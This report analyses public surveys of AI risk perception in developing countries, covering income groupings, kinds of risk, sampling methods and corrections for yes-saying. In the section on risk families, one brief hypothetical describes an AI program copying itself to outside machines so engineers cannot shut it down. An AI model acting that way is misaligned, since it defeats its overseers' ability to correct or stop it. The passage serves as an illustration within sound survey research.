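# How publics and experts in developing countries rank the risks of AI, and how far the surveys can be trusted

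## The question, the countries and the kinds of risk

Since the mid-2010s, polling companies and universities have run hundreds of public surveys on what people expect from artificial intelligence (AI), what worries them about it and what they want governments to do. Most were in rich countries, but a growing number now include India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia. The surveys' questions range from everyday matters such as jobs and fraud to the possibility that people lose control of AI systems altogether.

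People in many developing countries are more hopeful about AI than people in the West. Stanford HAI (2026), the Stanford University institute that publishes a yearly index of AI trends, ranks Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore as the most optimistic countries. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Great Britain, but people there were still less optimistic than those in parts of Asia and Latin America.

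On some questions, hopeful people see more danger than less hopeful people do. For its *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024), the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 33 countries how likely various events were. In Indonesia 85% thought AI would probably lead to many job losses in their country, against 61% in the United States. In Malaysia 64% thought it likely that a rogue AI program "that can't be shut down" would cause significant havoc, against 27% in Great Britain. Ipsos repeated the question about job losses a year later for its *Predictions 2026 Report* (2025), and also asked whether AI would create many jobs. The table gives the percentage who called each event likely.

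| Country | AI will create many jobs (2025) | AI will cost many jobs (2024) | AI will cost many jobs (2025) | Rogue AI will cause havoc (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 68 | 85 | 76 | 54 |
| Malaysia | 67 | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| India | 57 | 59 | 62 | 53 |
| South Africa | 51 | 68 | 72 | 40 |
| Brazil | 50 | 68 | 61 | 39 |
| United States | 40 | 61 | 69 | 34 |
| Great Britain | 30 | 60 | 69 | 27 |

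The pattern is less consistent than the headline figures suggest. Indians were never more likely than Americans to expect heavy job losses. Brazilians were more likely to expect them in 2024, by seven points, but less likely a year later, by eight. On rogue AI, all five developing countries in the table score above both Western ones, though Brazil's lead over the United States is only five points, and Ipsos puts the precision of a 1,000-person online poll at plus or minus 3.5 points. The comparison itself is also open to doubt, because Ipsos describes most of its samples in poorer countries as more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and some respondents may be readier than others to call any event likely. Kenya and Nigeria are missing because South Africa was the only African country that Ipsos polled.

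The two questions are which AI risks people in developing countries rank first and whether their ranking differs from the Western one. The answers depend on what counts as a developing country, what counts as a risk, and what it means to rank one first.

### Which countries count as developing

In this report, developing countries are those that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income. The Bank sorts economies by gross national income per person, which is roughly the average yearly income of a country's residents. For the year to June 2026, it set the upper limit at $1,135 for low-income economies, $4,495 for lower-middle-income economies and $13,935 for upper-middle-income economies. In all, 129 economies fall below the high-income line. India, Kenya and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, while Brazil, China, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa are upper-middle-income.

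The World Bank updates its income groups every July. According to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026), six countries moved up a group this year and none moved down, but none entered the high-income group, so the set of developing countries stayed the same. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its calculated income per head, rather than because people had become richer.

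Other labels divide countries differently. The World Bank classes Singapore as a high-income economy, but the UN's *World Economic Situation and Prospects 2026* (2026) lists it among the developing economies of East Asia. "Global South" has no official membership, so anyone who uses the UN list instead will count Singapore as southern. "Emerging economies" is an even looser term. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) divides the world into "advanced" and "emerging market and developing" economies, and its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) describes the split as "not based on strict criteria". The IMF began counting Bulgaria as advanced when the country adopted the euro in January 2026, though the World Bank already classed it as high-income. Survey companies write their own lists of emerging economies, which can include high-income countries such as Saudi Arabia.

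The way countries are grouped can change a finding. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, Singapore and Indonesia tied for the highest share of people who expected AI to destroy jobs, at 76%. Both countries would count as part of the "Global South", but grouping by income would separate them because Singapore is rich.

Developing countries also differ from one another. Indonesia and Brazil are in the same income group, but their 2025 figures on job losses were 15 points apart, about twice the gap between Indonesia and the United States. An average across the group would describe neither country. The term "Western samples" covers respondents in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. It excludes Japan, a rich country with some of the lowest figures on both AI risks.

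### Four families of risk

Most of the dangers that surveys ask about fall into four families, which differ in how the harm comes about.

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI, such as scams, cyberattacks and weapons. For example, a fraudster might clone a woman's voice from a short recording, then phone her mother using the cloned voice and beg for money.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. For example, a company might give an AI program full access to its computer network, and the program might copy itself to outside machines so that the engineers cannot switch it off. The Ipsos question about a rogue program falls into this category.

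AI can cause economic harm even when nobody uses it to commit a crime and it works as its owners intended. For example, a call centre in Nairobi might dismiss half its staff because a chatbot now answers the telephones.

The remaining family of risks is unintended errors or unfairness in ordinary use. For example, a lender's scoring program might turn down a market trader because its developers trained it on people with monthly salaries, and her irregular income resembles that of a borrower about to default.

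Respondents do not always distinguish these kinds of risk, and some questions make it hard to. A respondent who worries about "false information from AI" could be thinking of an error, such as a chatbot inventing a dose for a medicine, or of misuse, such as someone using a chatbot to mass-produce leaflets for a fake cure. The two problems call for different remedies.

The families also leave some concerns out. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by an advisory body that the UN set up in October 2023, lists biased systems and chatbots' fabrications (errors), disinformation (misuse) and upheaval at work (economic harm). It adds AI's energy use and "missed uses", meaning benefits that a country forgoes because it lacks the skills, equipment or trust to adopt AI. If a survey offers only harms from AI, respondents cannot say that their main fear is going without it.

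### Four meanings of "ranking"

When a newspaper reports that a country "ranks" job loss as the top AI risk, the pollster may have asked any of several questions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview of opinion research by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), stresses that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. Four measures matter for risks. Concern is how much a risk troubles people. Expected likelihood is how probable they think it is. Expected severity is how bad they think it would be if it happened. Priority for action is what they want governments or companies to deal with first.

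One person can rank the risks differently on each. Grace, an invented respondent, runs a phone shop in Nairobi and has a son who works in a call centre.

| What the interviewer asks about | Grace's first | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | Job loss | Voice-cloning scams | AI that nobody can shut down |
| Likelihood | Voice-cloning scams | Job loss | AI that nobody can shut down |
| Severity | AI that nobody can shut down | Job loss | Voice-cloning scams |
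| Priority for action | Voice-cloning scams | AI that nobody can shut down | Job loss |

Grace's answers are consistent, but her top AI risk depends on the question. She worries most about her son's job. She is certain there will be more scam calls, because they already reach her customers every week. She finds an AI beyond anyone's control far-fetched, but she can imagine nothing worse. She wants the government to tackle scams first, because the police and the phone companies could act right away, and job loss last, because she doubts that any government could prevent it. If three pollsters each asked Grace a different question, one about concern, one about likelihood and one about severity, they could honestly publish three different "top AI risks" for Kenya.

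Published surveys differ in this way. The Ipsos questions measure expected likelihood, so a Malaysian who calls a rogue AI likely has not said whether she worries about it. A 2019 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe comes closer to measuring severity. It found that 34% thought high-level AI might be harmful, including 12% who feared a catastrophe. Those figures are not directly comparable with the Malaysian 64%, because the questions were different. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions and found that the vast majority concern what people know or believe about AI. There is much less evidence on how people feel about it or what they would do.

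"Ranking" is also ambiguous because it can mean comparing countries on a single risk or the order in which one country's respondents place several risks, the within-country ranking. A country can score high on a risk that its own respondents place below others. In 2024 the share of people who expected a rogue AI to cause havoc ranged from 17% in Hungary to 64% in Malaysia, yet in all 33 countries more people expected AI to cost many jobs. Indians were about twice as likely as Britons to expect a rogue AI, and the gap between the two risks was 6 points in India, compared with 33 in Great Britain.

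### Who is missing from AI governance and from the research

The order matters because governments and international bodies cannot work on every AI risk at once, and a few rich countries dominate the bodies that choose. The United Nations advisory body counted which states had joined seven prominent initiatives:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, and those of the G20 group of large economies (both 2019);
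- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024);
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023);
- the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024).

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had joined none. These included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

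The counting rules make the exclusion look somewhat worse than it is. The advisory body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own instruments, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and it did not count membership of the European Union or the African Union as participation. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia, the five countries that pollsters survey most readily, are also unrepresentative here, because they all signed the Bletchley declaration and so are not among the 118. Ipsos polled none of the 48 absent African states.

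The advisory body argues for including the missing states because people affected by a technology should have a say in governing it, and because rules that cover only part of the world will fail to prevent arms races or catch incidents that cross borders. Neither reason depends on the missing states wanting something different from the states already included, and their absence is not evidence that they want something different.

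Three things would have to be true to show that wider participation changes priorities. First, people or experts in the absent countries would have to rank the risks in a different order, because more worry about every risk in the same order would give no reason to rearrange an agenda. Second, their governments would have to press for that order. Third, the agenda, text or budget of some international body would have to shift after they joined, or differ from that of a narrower body working on the same subject. If a broad body and a narrow one produced much the same list, that would count against the idea. Opinion surveys can test only the first condition, and the most useful survey questions are those about priority for action.

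Research of that kind is scarce outside the West and East Asia. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and early 2025. The United States was the subject of 28.3% of them. Germany, Britain and China were each the subject of between 8% and 10%, Australia and Japan of 6% each, and India and South Korea of 5.6% each. Another 10.4% compared several countries. India, with about 14 studies to the United States' 71, is the only one of these eight countries outside the West and East Asia.

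Part of the gap may come from how Biały and colleagues searched. They used English keywords in two databases and then followed up the references they found, a method likely to miss work in Portuguese or Indonesian. But Dreksler and colleagues, working separately, also call the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in AI surveys, and warn against applying their own mainly American and British findings elsewhere. Research on loss of control is scarce in rich countries too. Biały and colleagues found that the empirical studies almost never covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks.

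## Who was asked

Some pollsters working in developing countries send interviewers from door to door, but most survey people who have signed up to answer questions online. Such people are unusual in a country like Kenya, where about half of adults say they have heard nothing about AI.

### The large cross-national surveys

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, provides most of the door-to-door evidence. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's early 2025 interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries, alongside results from separate samples in a 25th, the United States. Nine of the 25 are developing countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey. Pew interviewed people in person in all nine.

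Pew extended the survey to 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports the results on AI. Pew Research Center lists Bangladesh, Ghana, Pakistan and the Philippines among the additions. India had 3,566 respondents, compared with about 1,040 each in Pakistan and Bangladesh (Pew Research Center, 2026). The South Asian interviews were again face to face, according to *Methodology* (Poushter, Gubbala and Miner, 2026).

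Most of the other large surveys run online. Ipsos has two yearly series, the AI Monitor and Predictions, and in 2025 it also ran a 21-country survey that Google paid for. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne (2025), reports on more than 48,000 people. The consulting firm KPMG partly funded it. *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* is by GlobeScan, an opinion research company that asks about AI alongside other global problems.

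Three more surveys are often cited. GZERO Media (2026) reports a poll by the British research firm Public First in which the seven "emerging" countries are Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024) is from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto. *Existential threats* presents polling for The Elders, a group of former presidents and other retired leaders.

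The 2019 World Risk Poll is the broadest and oldest of the surveys. Neudert, Knuutila and Howard analysed 154,195 people's answers to it in *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*. A dash in the table marks a detail missing from a survey's public summary.

| Survey | Interviews | Countries | People | How the pollster reached them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | 2019 | 142 | 154,195 | Face to face or by telephone |
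| Toronto GPO-AI | Published 2024 | 21 | – | – |
| The Elders | August 2024 | 5 | 10,659 | – |
| Melbourne/KPMG | Published 2025 | 47 | Over 48,000 | Online |
| Pew 2025 | January–June 2025 | 25 | 28,333, plus 5,023 in the US | Face to face in developing countries; mostly telephone elsewhere |
| GlobeScan | July–August 2025 | 33 | 31,960 | Online |
| Google/Ipsos | September–October 2025 | 21 | About 21,000 | Online |
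| Ipsos Predictions 2026 | October–November 2025 | 30 | 23,642 | Online |
| Pew 2026 | February–May 2026 | 37 | 42,092, plus 3,566 in India | Face to face in South Asia |
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | March–April 2026 | 32 | 23,532 | Online |
| Public First | Published June 2026 | 15 | Over 18,000 | – |

The survey totals combine small national samples. For the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 people each in India and Brazil but only 500 each in Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and South Africa. Even a perfectly random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The Elders' samples were larger, at about 2,000 people in each of five countries (Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States), but the country figures add up to 10,452, which does not match the published total.

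The surveys almost entirely leave out the poorest countries. Pew, Ipsos, GlobeScan and Public First polled no low-income countries. The World Risk Poll reached some, but three years before ChatGPT appeared. Newer evidence may come from the polling company Gallup. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes a 2026 survey of AI awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports Gallup results for 37 countries.

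Several sponsors sell AI or advice about it, including Microsoft, which is Gallup's partner, and KPMG, which advises companies on technology. The Melbourne researchers state that they worked independently of KPMG, and nothing suggests that any sponsor altered a result. A sponsor may still influence which questions are asked. The findings Ipsos highlights from the Google survey include most respondents' excitement about AI tutors and AI medical diagnosis.

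### Door-to-door samples and online panels

Pew designs its surveys to describe all the adults in a country. For a face-to-face probability sample, a pollster typically divides the country into small areas and picks some of them at random, giving populous areas a better chance. Interviewers then visit a random set of homes in each chosen area and question one randomly chosen adult per home. A woman who cannot read and has never been online can be selected, and the pollster can calculate how likely that was. The method is slow and expensive, and it misses some people because interviewers usually stay away from places that are dangerous or very hard to reach.

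People in a probability sample can also answer online. Most of Pew's American respondents answer online, but Pew found them by drawing home addresses at random. Its Australian sample is also an online panel recruited at random.

Most online panels consist of volunteers, who often sign up for small rewards. From these volunteers, the pollster invites a group whose mix of ages and sexes resembles the census. People without internet access cannot be on the panel, and everyone else's chance of being on it is unknown.

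Pollsters try to correct such samples by weighting, or counting some people's answers more than others'. Suppose two thirds of a country's adults live in villages, but only one in ten panel members does. Counting each villager's answer 6.7 times and each town dweller's 0.37 times gives villagers the right share of the sample. But the villagers on the panel own smartphones, pay for data and like filling in questionnaires, and weighting uses their answers to represent neighbours who do none of those things.

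Rutgers University's *Generative AI* tracker estimates how many Indians use chatbots and similar tools. It weighted its online responses by age, gender and urban or rural residence, and added face-to-face interviews in rural Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. It still describes its figures as upper-bound estimates, because people who answer surveys online are more likely than others to use AI.

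In a technical note that SME Channels reprinted in *The New Nerve Centre of Hope*, Ipsos warns that its results for India, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and eight other poorer countries reflect "the views of the more 'connected' segment of these populations". Argentina is the only developing country whose sample Ipsos treats as representative of the general population.

The Indian sample for the 2026 AI Monitor is even narrower. Ipsos recruited all 1,000 respondents from "NCCS A", the top group in a scheme that Indian market researchers use to classify households by education and possessions. The company's Indian report calls them affluent online consumers, and the head of Ipsos India described the results as a "more urban centric view". The sample excludes poorer Indians and most villagers.

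Ipsos has not always sampled India this way, which makes trends hard to interpret. For a July 2025 survey of consumer confidence, it interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face and included urban people from classes A, B and C, according to Autocar Pro's *India Maintains Second-Highest Consumer Sentiment Score Globally in July 2025* (2025). If the 2025 AI Monitor used the same design, the switch to class A could explain part of the apparent rise in the share of Indians excited about AI, from 65% in 2025, as reported by Apeejay News, to 79% in 2026.

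Online panels in Kenya and Nigeria probably miss even more people. Pew found that 49% of Kenyans and 32% of Nigerians had heard nothing at all about AI, and few of them are likely to answer online surveys. GlobeScan describes its online survey as representative, but a panel can match a country's mix of ages and sexes and still leave out Kenyans who have only basic phones or, if the questionnaire is in English, Nigerians who speak only Hausa.

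The choice of method may even reverse a finding. Poushter and colleagues report that people in richer countries have heard more about AI. The correlation between a country's output per person and the share of adults who have heard a lot about AI is 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Gillespie and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their "emerging economies", which range from Nigeria to Saudi Arabia, 80% of respondents used AI regularly, against 58% in advanced economies, and 64% reported knowing about it, against 46%. The two teams asked different questions, and people in different countries may judge their own knowledge by different standards. But the same pattern would also appear if panels in poorer countries mainly reached people who already use AI.

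### Are Indians worried about AI?

Survey results for India can differ widely. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), only 19% of Indian adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Among the 25 countries, only South Korea had a lower share, and the United States had the highest, at 50%. GlobeScan found that 40% of India's Generation Z (born roughly between 1997 and 2012) considered the dangers of AI "very serious". India and the United States tied for the highest share among 33 countries.

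A third survey, by the research firm Forrester, questioned about 1,500 people in India's big cities. Outlook Business reports in *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* that 45% of them believed AI poses a serious threat to society, compared with 36% in Australia. In Pew's survey the order was reversed, with 49% of Australians and 19% of Indians mainly concerned about AI.

This is partly because 26% of Indians gave Pew no answer. Pew counts them in the total, which lowers the share in every other category. Counting only people who expressed a view raises the share of Indians who were mainly concerned from 19% to 26%.

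| Country | More concerned than excited, all adults (%) | No answer (%) | More concerned than excited, among those who answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19 | 26 | 26 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 20 | 30 |
| South Africa | 30 | 10 | 33 |
| Kenya | 31 | 10 | 34 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 5 | 34 |
| Brazil | 48 | 5 | 51 |
| United States | 50 | 1 | 51 |

The correction shrinks the gap between India and the United States from 31 points to 25. It assumes that people who gave no answer would have answered like everyone else, which may be wrong. But even if all of them had been mainly concerned, the figures would be 45% for India and 44% for Nigeria, both still below the American one, so missing answers cannot explain the whole difference. Missing answers can also distort comparisons between years within a country. Pew Research Center (2026) warns that some of its 2023 results for India are not directly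 comparable with this year's because non-response rates differ so much.

The three pollsters surveyed very different groups of Indians. In Forrester's sample 95% knew about AI, while in Pew's only 46% had heard even a little about it. Across its 25 countries, Pew found that younger people, better-educated people and those online almost constantly tended to be more positive about AI. If that holds in India, GlobeScan's and Forrester's younger, more urban samples should have been less concerned than Pew's. But Forrester found some evidence to the contrary, since Indians who knew more about AI were more likely to consider it biased.

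GlobeScan's figure is somewhat uncertain because it covers only Generation Z. The company polled an average of about 970 people per country. If a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, the Indian result rests on roughly 240 people, with a margin of error of at least six points. India's tie with the United States could easily be due to chance, but its lead over China, where the figure was 13%, is too large for that.

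The wording of the questions probably matters more than any of this. Pew made people weigh concern against excitement. GlobeScan asked how serious a problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" are, and Forrester asked about a threat to society, so people could report serious dangers in either survey and still be excited about the technology. Many Indians seem to be both worried and excited. In the 2026 AI Monitor, 79% of the affluent Indians Ipsos surveyed said AI made them excited and 63% said it made them nervous, so at least 42% said both. Pew offered an "equally concerned and excited" option, which 39% of Indians chose. Among Indians who answered Pew's question, 78% were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 90% of Americans. Yes-saying, the habit of agreeing with a statement whatever its content, may also have raised the other two figures.

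The two surveys also disagree about Brazil, but in the opposite direction. Pew found Brazilians almost as concerned as Americans, while in GlobeScan's survey only 23% of young Brazilians called the dangers very serious, 17 points fewer than young Americans. So GlobeScan's method does not simply inflate worry in developing countries.

No pollster has asked the same Indians both Pew's question and GlobeScan's, so the effects of wording and sampling cannot be fully separated. The two results are compatible, however. Indians as a whole are less likely than Americans to be more concerned than excited about AI, but a large minority of young or urban Indians consider it dangerous. Neither result supports the claim that Indians are unworried, or that they are the most worried people in the world.

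### People who have barely heard of AI

Before asking how people felt about AI, Pew described it in one sentence, as technology that learns tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much they had heard or read about it. In Japan 53% had heard a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Even among Indians under 35, the share was only 19%.

Many people who had not heard of AI still said how they felt about it. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI and another 4% did not answer, so 53% reported no awareness of it. Only 10% declined to say whether AI made them concerned or excited. Even if all of them were among the 53%, the remaining 43% of Kenyan adults gave an opinion without having reported any awareness of AI, and they made up nearly half of all Kenyans who gave one. The last column of the table gives this minimum for eight countries.

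| Country | Heard a lot (%) | Heard nothing (%) | No answer about awareness (%) | Gave an opinion without reporting awareness (minimum, % of all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| United States | 47 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| South Africa | 30 | 34 | 6 | 30 |
| Brazil | 22 | 30 | 1 | 26 |
| Indonesia | 18 | 43 | 3 | 41 |
| Nigeria | 17 | 32 | 6 | 18 |
| India | 14 | 35 | 19 | 28 |
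| Kenya | 12 | 49 | 4 | 43 |

There is a good case for ignoring these answers. Someone who learned a minute ago that a computer can recognise pictures has had no chance to think about what such computers might do. When an interviewer offers a list of options, people often pick one to avoid seeming ignorant. Political scientists call the result a "non-attitude", because the same person might well choose a different option the next day. If nearly half of the Kenyan answers are non-attitudes, comparing them with American answers mixes views about AI with reactions to Pew's one-sentence description.

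Leaving these people out also skews the sample. Pew found that women, older people and people with less education had generally heard less about AI, so a pollster who drops the unaware ends up with a younger, better-educated and more male sample. In Kenya, that would remove half the adult population. Even a door-to-door survey would then have the same weakness as an online panel. The people removed will also live with whatever AI does to jobs, loans and phone fraud. Some may already know these harms without knowing the term, such as a shopkeeper who has lost money to a caller using an AI imitation of her brother's voice.

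Pew asked everyone its question about concern, while Gallup skips questions about attitudes for respondents who have not heard of AI. Gallup includes people who have heard of AI but never used it, many of whom gave reasoned answers in its test interviews. A Pew figure for Kenya therefore describes all adults, while a Gallup figure would describe only those who have heard of AI. Someone comparing the two could mistake a difference in who was asked for a change in opinion.

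A government deciding which harms to tackle first has good reason to count the answers of people who have never heard of AI, provided the pollster describes the harms in everyday words. Their answers are much weaker evidence on whether AI systems might escape human control, because that is hard to judge without some idea of what AI is. This problem should shrink over time, since Lippert reports that awareness of AI grew in 2026.

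## How the question was put and how people answer

When people with no settled view of AI answer a survey, they fall back on habits that differ between countries. One is acquiescence, or yes-saying, which can lead people to call events likely as well as to agree with statements. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) describes respondents who choose "true", "agree" and "yes" more readily than "false", "disagree" and "no". Another is extreme answering, where people favour the ends of a scale, so that one person says "strongly agree" and another with the same opinion says "somewhat agree". Some respondents also say what they think the interviewer would like to hear. Any of these habits can make two countries look different when their people think alike.

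### Where each habit is common

Yes-saying is easiest to see when a questionnaire contains opposing statements, because nobody who judges them on their content can agree with most of them. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues asked 7,122 adults in 33 countries to rate 19 such statements, ten worded one way and nine the other, from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The statements covered topics such as neighbourhood life and whether people can change. Someone with no leaning towards yes or no would average about 3.5.

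| Group | Average agreement (1 to 6) | Answers at either end of the scale (out of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, Muslims | 4.03 | 4.90 |
| Peru, rural | 4.01 | 6.93 |
| Ghana, Ashanti | 3.94 | 6.48 |
| Malaysia | 3.93 | 3.00 |
| Uganda, Baganda | 3.92 | 3.15 |
| Brazil, central | 3.53 | 6.76 |
| Thailand | 3.51 | 2.58 |
| United States, Colorado | 3.49 | 5.30 |
| United Kingdom, urban | 3.46 | 4.02 |

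Answering habits differ among the developing countries. Brazilians and Thais said yes about as often as Americans, while Malaysians and Ghanaians did so more often. Extreme answers were common in Brazil and Ghana but rare in Malaysia and Thailand. Only about a quarter of the variation in yes-saying was between groups, and the rest was between people in the same group. The figures are a rough guide to whole countries, since Smith and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, community groups and students' relatives. They had no samples from India, Indonesia, Kenya or Nigeria.

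Yes-saying tends to be more common in poorer countries. Van Dijk, Datema and colleagues (2009), in *Acquiescence and Extremity in Cross-National Surveys*, reanalysed eight rounds of an international social survey with up to 31 countries, most of them European. The typical correlation between yes-saying and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, was −0.52, which leaves almost three quarters of the differences in yes-saying between countries unexplained. Extreme answering was unrelated to a country's wealth.

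A country's yes-saying score also depends on the type of question. Smith and colleagues had the same people read short descriptions of imaginary characters and say how similar they themselves were to each. Thais were among the most frequent yes-sayers on these questions, and Ugandans among the least. Across the study's 55 groups, the correlation between yes-saying on the two types of question was only 0.11, compared with 0.83 for extreme answering. Ipsos's Predictions surveys use a third type, "likely or unlikely", so a country's score on agree-or-disagree statements may be a poor guide to how its people answer those surveys.

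Extreme answering matters most when a pollster reports only the strongest answers. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) presents a survey of 13,515 internet users that Ipsos ran in 16 countries in early 2025. In the two African countries, Kenya and South Africa, 86% agreed that their government needs to do more to regulate AI, against 80% in North America. The share who agreed strongly was 51% in the African countries and 35% in North America. The gap is therefore 6 points for overall agreement and 16 for strong agreement. Kenyans and South Africans may feel more strongly about regulation, or they may choose the end of the scale more readily, and one question is not enough to tell which.

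The wish to please an interviewer may be a smaller problem. *Measuring the psychological drivers of participation in collective action*, a study of efforts against domestic violence in Mumbai, compared people who filled in the questionnaire themselves with people who answered an interviewer. Almost the same share of each group (87% and 86%) agreed that neighbours could stop domestic violence by working together, and the groups differed by less than five points on seven of ten questions. AI is a less sensitive topic than domestic violence, though people might still claim to know about AI, or to be excited by it, to seem modern.

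Surveys without an interviewer have other problems. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* describes an apparent effect of yes-saying that disappeared when the researchers repeated their experiment with a larger and better online panel. Inattentive and fraudulent respondents had produced the effect, and attention-check questions did not fully solve the problem.

### Will AI destroy jobs or create them?

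Researchers can check an AI survey for yes-saying simply by asking about two opposite outcomes. In late 2024 Ipsos asked about both job losses and job creation. The table gives percentages of respondents, and the rest chose neither answer.

| Country | Many jobs lost: likely | Many jobs lost: unlikely | Many jobs created: likely | Many jobs created: unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 85 | 13 | 74 | 23 |
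| Philippines | 81 | 16 | 43 | 51 |
| Germany | 58 | 28 | 29 | 59 |
| Japan | 42 | 43 | 33 | 47 |

Since 85 and 74 add up to 159, at least 59% of Indonesians must have called both events likely. In Germany the overlap could be anything from nobody to 29%. Van Dijk and colleagues measure yes-saying by subtracting the "no" answers from the "yes" answers for each of two opposed sets of statements and averaging the results. For one pair of statements, with L for the percentage who say "likely" and U for the percentage who say "unlikely", the formula is:

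yes-saying = ½ × [(L₁ − U₁) + (L₂ − U₂)]

Indonesia scores 61.5, the Philippines 28.5, Germany 0 and Japan −7.5, on a scale from −100 to 100.

These scores are an imperfect measure of yes-saying because both statements can be true. AI could close call centres in Jakarta and create work in software and data centres in the same year. The jobs lost and the jobs created could both be "many", whichever number is larger. People therefore have good reason to call both statements likely if they expect AI to transform the economy, or to reject both if they expect little change. A stricter pair would be "AI will leave the country with more jobs in total" and "AI will leave the country with fewer jobs in total".

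The Indonesian answers could therefore reflect either a habit of saying yes or a belief that AI will change a great deal. When Ipsos asked again a year later, at least 44% of Indonesians still expected both job losses and new jobs, which fits either explanation. The Filipino answers are evidence against treating every high figure as yes-saying, because Filipinos were almost as likely as Indonesians to expect job losses but far less likely to expect new jobs. People in other countries also give such pairs of answers. Across the 16 countries in the survey by Hampson and colleagues, 67% said they trusted the internet and 69% were concerned about its reliability, so at least 36% said both.

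### Subtracting a control item

A control item is a question unrelated to the subject that shows how readily people say yes. In its 2024 survey Ipsos also asked whether an asteroid would hit the Earth in the coming year, and whether aliens would visit. Ipsos did not present these as control items, but they can serve as such. If p is the percentage who call an AI risk likely and c the percentage who call the control event likely, the simplest correction is:

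corrected figure = p − c

In Indonesia, 48% thought an asteroid strike likely, compared with 15% in Germany and 9% in Japan. For aliens, the figures were 25%, 10% and 9%. The table applies both sets of figures to the question about job losses.

| Country | Jobs lost, uncorrected | Minus asteroid | Minus aliens | Asteroid, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 85 | 37 | 60 | 71 |
| Germany | 58 | 43 | 48 | 51 |
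| Japan | 42 | 33 | 33 | 36 |

Indonesia leads Germany by 27 points before the correction. Subtracting the asteroid figure puts Germany ahead by 6, while subtracting the alien figure leaves Indonesia ahead by 12.

The last column uses the asteroid figure in another way. Plain subtraction assumes that yes-saying adds the same number of points to every question. But somebody who sincerely expects job losses would have said "likely" anyway, so the habit adds nothing in that person's case. Suppose instead that a share c of the population calls everything likely and everyone else answers sincerely. The share of sincere respondents who expect job losses is then:

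corrected figure = (p − c) / (1 − c)

For Indonesia this gives (0.85 − 0.48) / 0.52, or 71%, which puts it back in the lead by 20 points. The result depends on which control item and formula are used, and the published percentages do not show which choices are right.

Both formulas assume that people call the control event likely purely out of habit. That is doubtful for the asteroid, since small ones hit the Earth every year and "likely" is a defensible answer. The formulas also assume that the habit is equally strong on every subject, but Van Dijk and colleagues found that it varied. In the same 16 countries, average yes-saying was 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1 for statements about social inequality and 0.07 for statements about the role of government.

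### Centring on each person's average

If respondents rate several risks, a researcher can subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's answers:

centred rating = rating − that person's average rating

Two invented respondents, Sari in Jakarta and Jonas in Berlin, rate scams, job loss and uncontrollable AI from 1 to 5. Sari answers 5, 4 and 3, and Jonas answers 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting each person's average, 4 for Sari and 2 for Jonas, leaves both with +1, 0 and −1. This correction treats their opinions as the same and the gap between their original scores as a difference in answering habits.

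That is right only if Sari's higher average comes from a habit of saying yes. If she really is more worried than Jonas about all three risks, centring removes the difference that a researcher comparing levels of worry is looking for. Smith and colleagues warn of this kind of overcorrection. They suggest using a statistical model to estimate yes-saying and attitudes together when the questionnaire includes statements worded in both directions.

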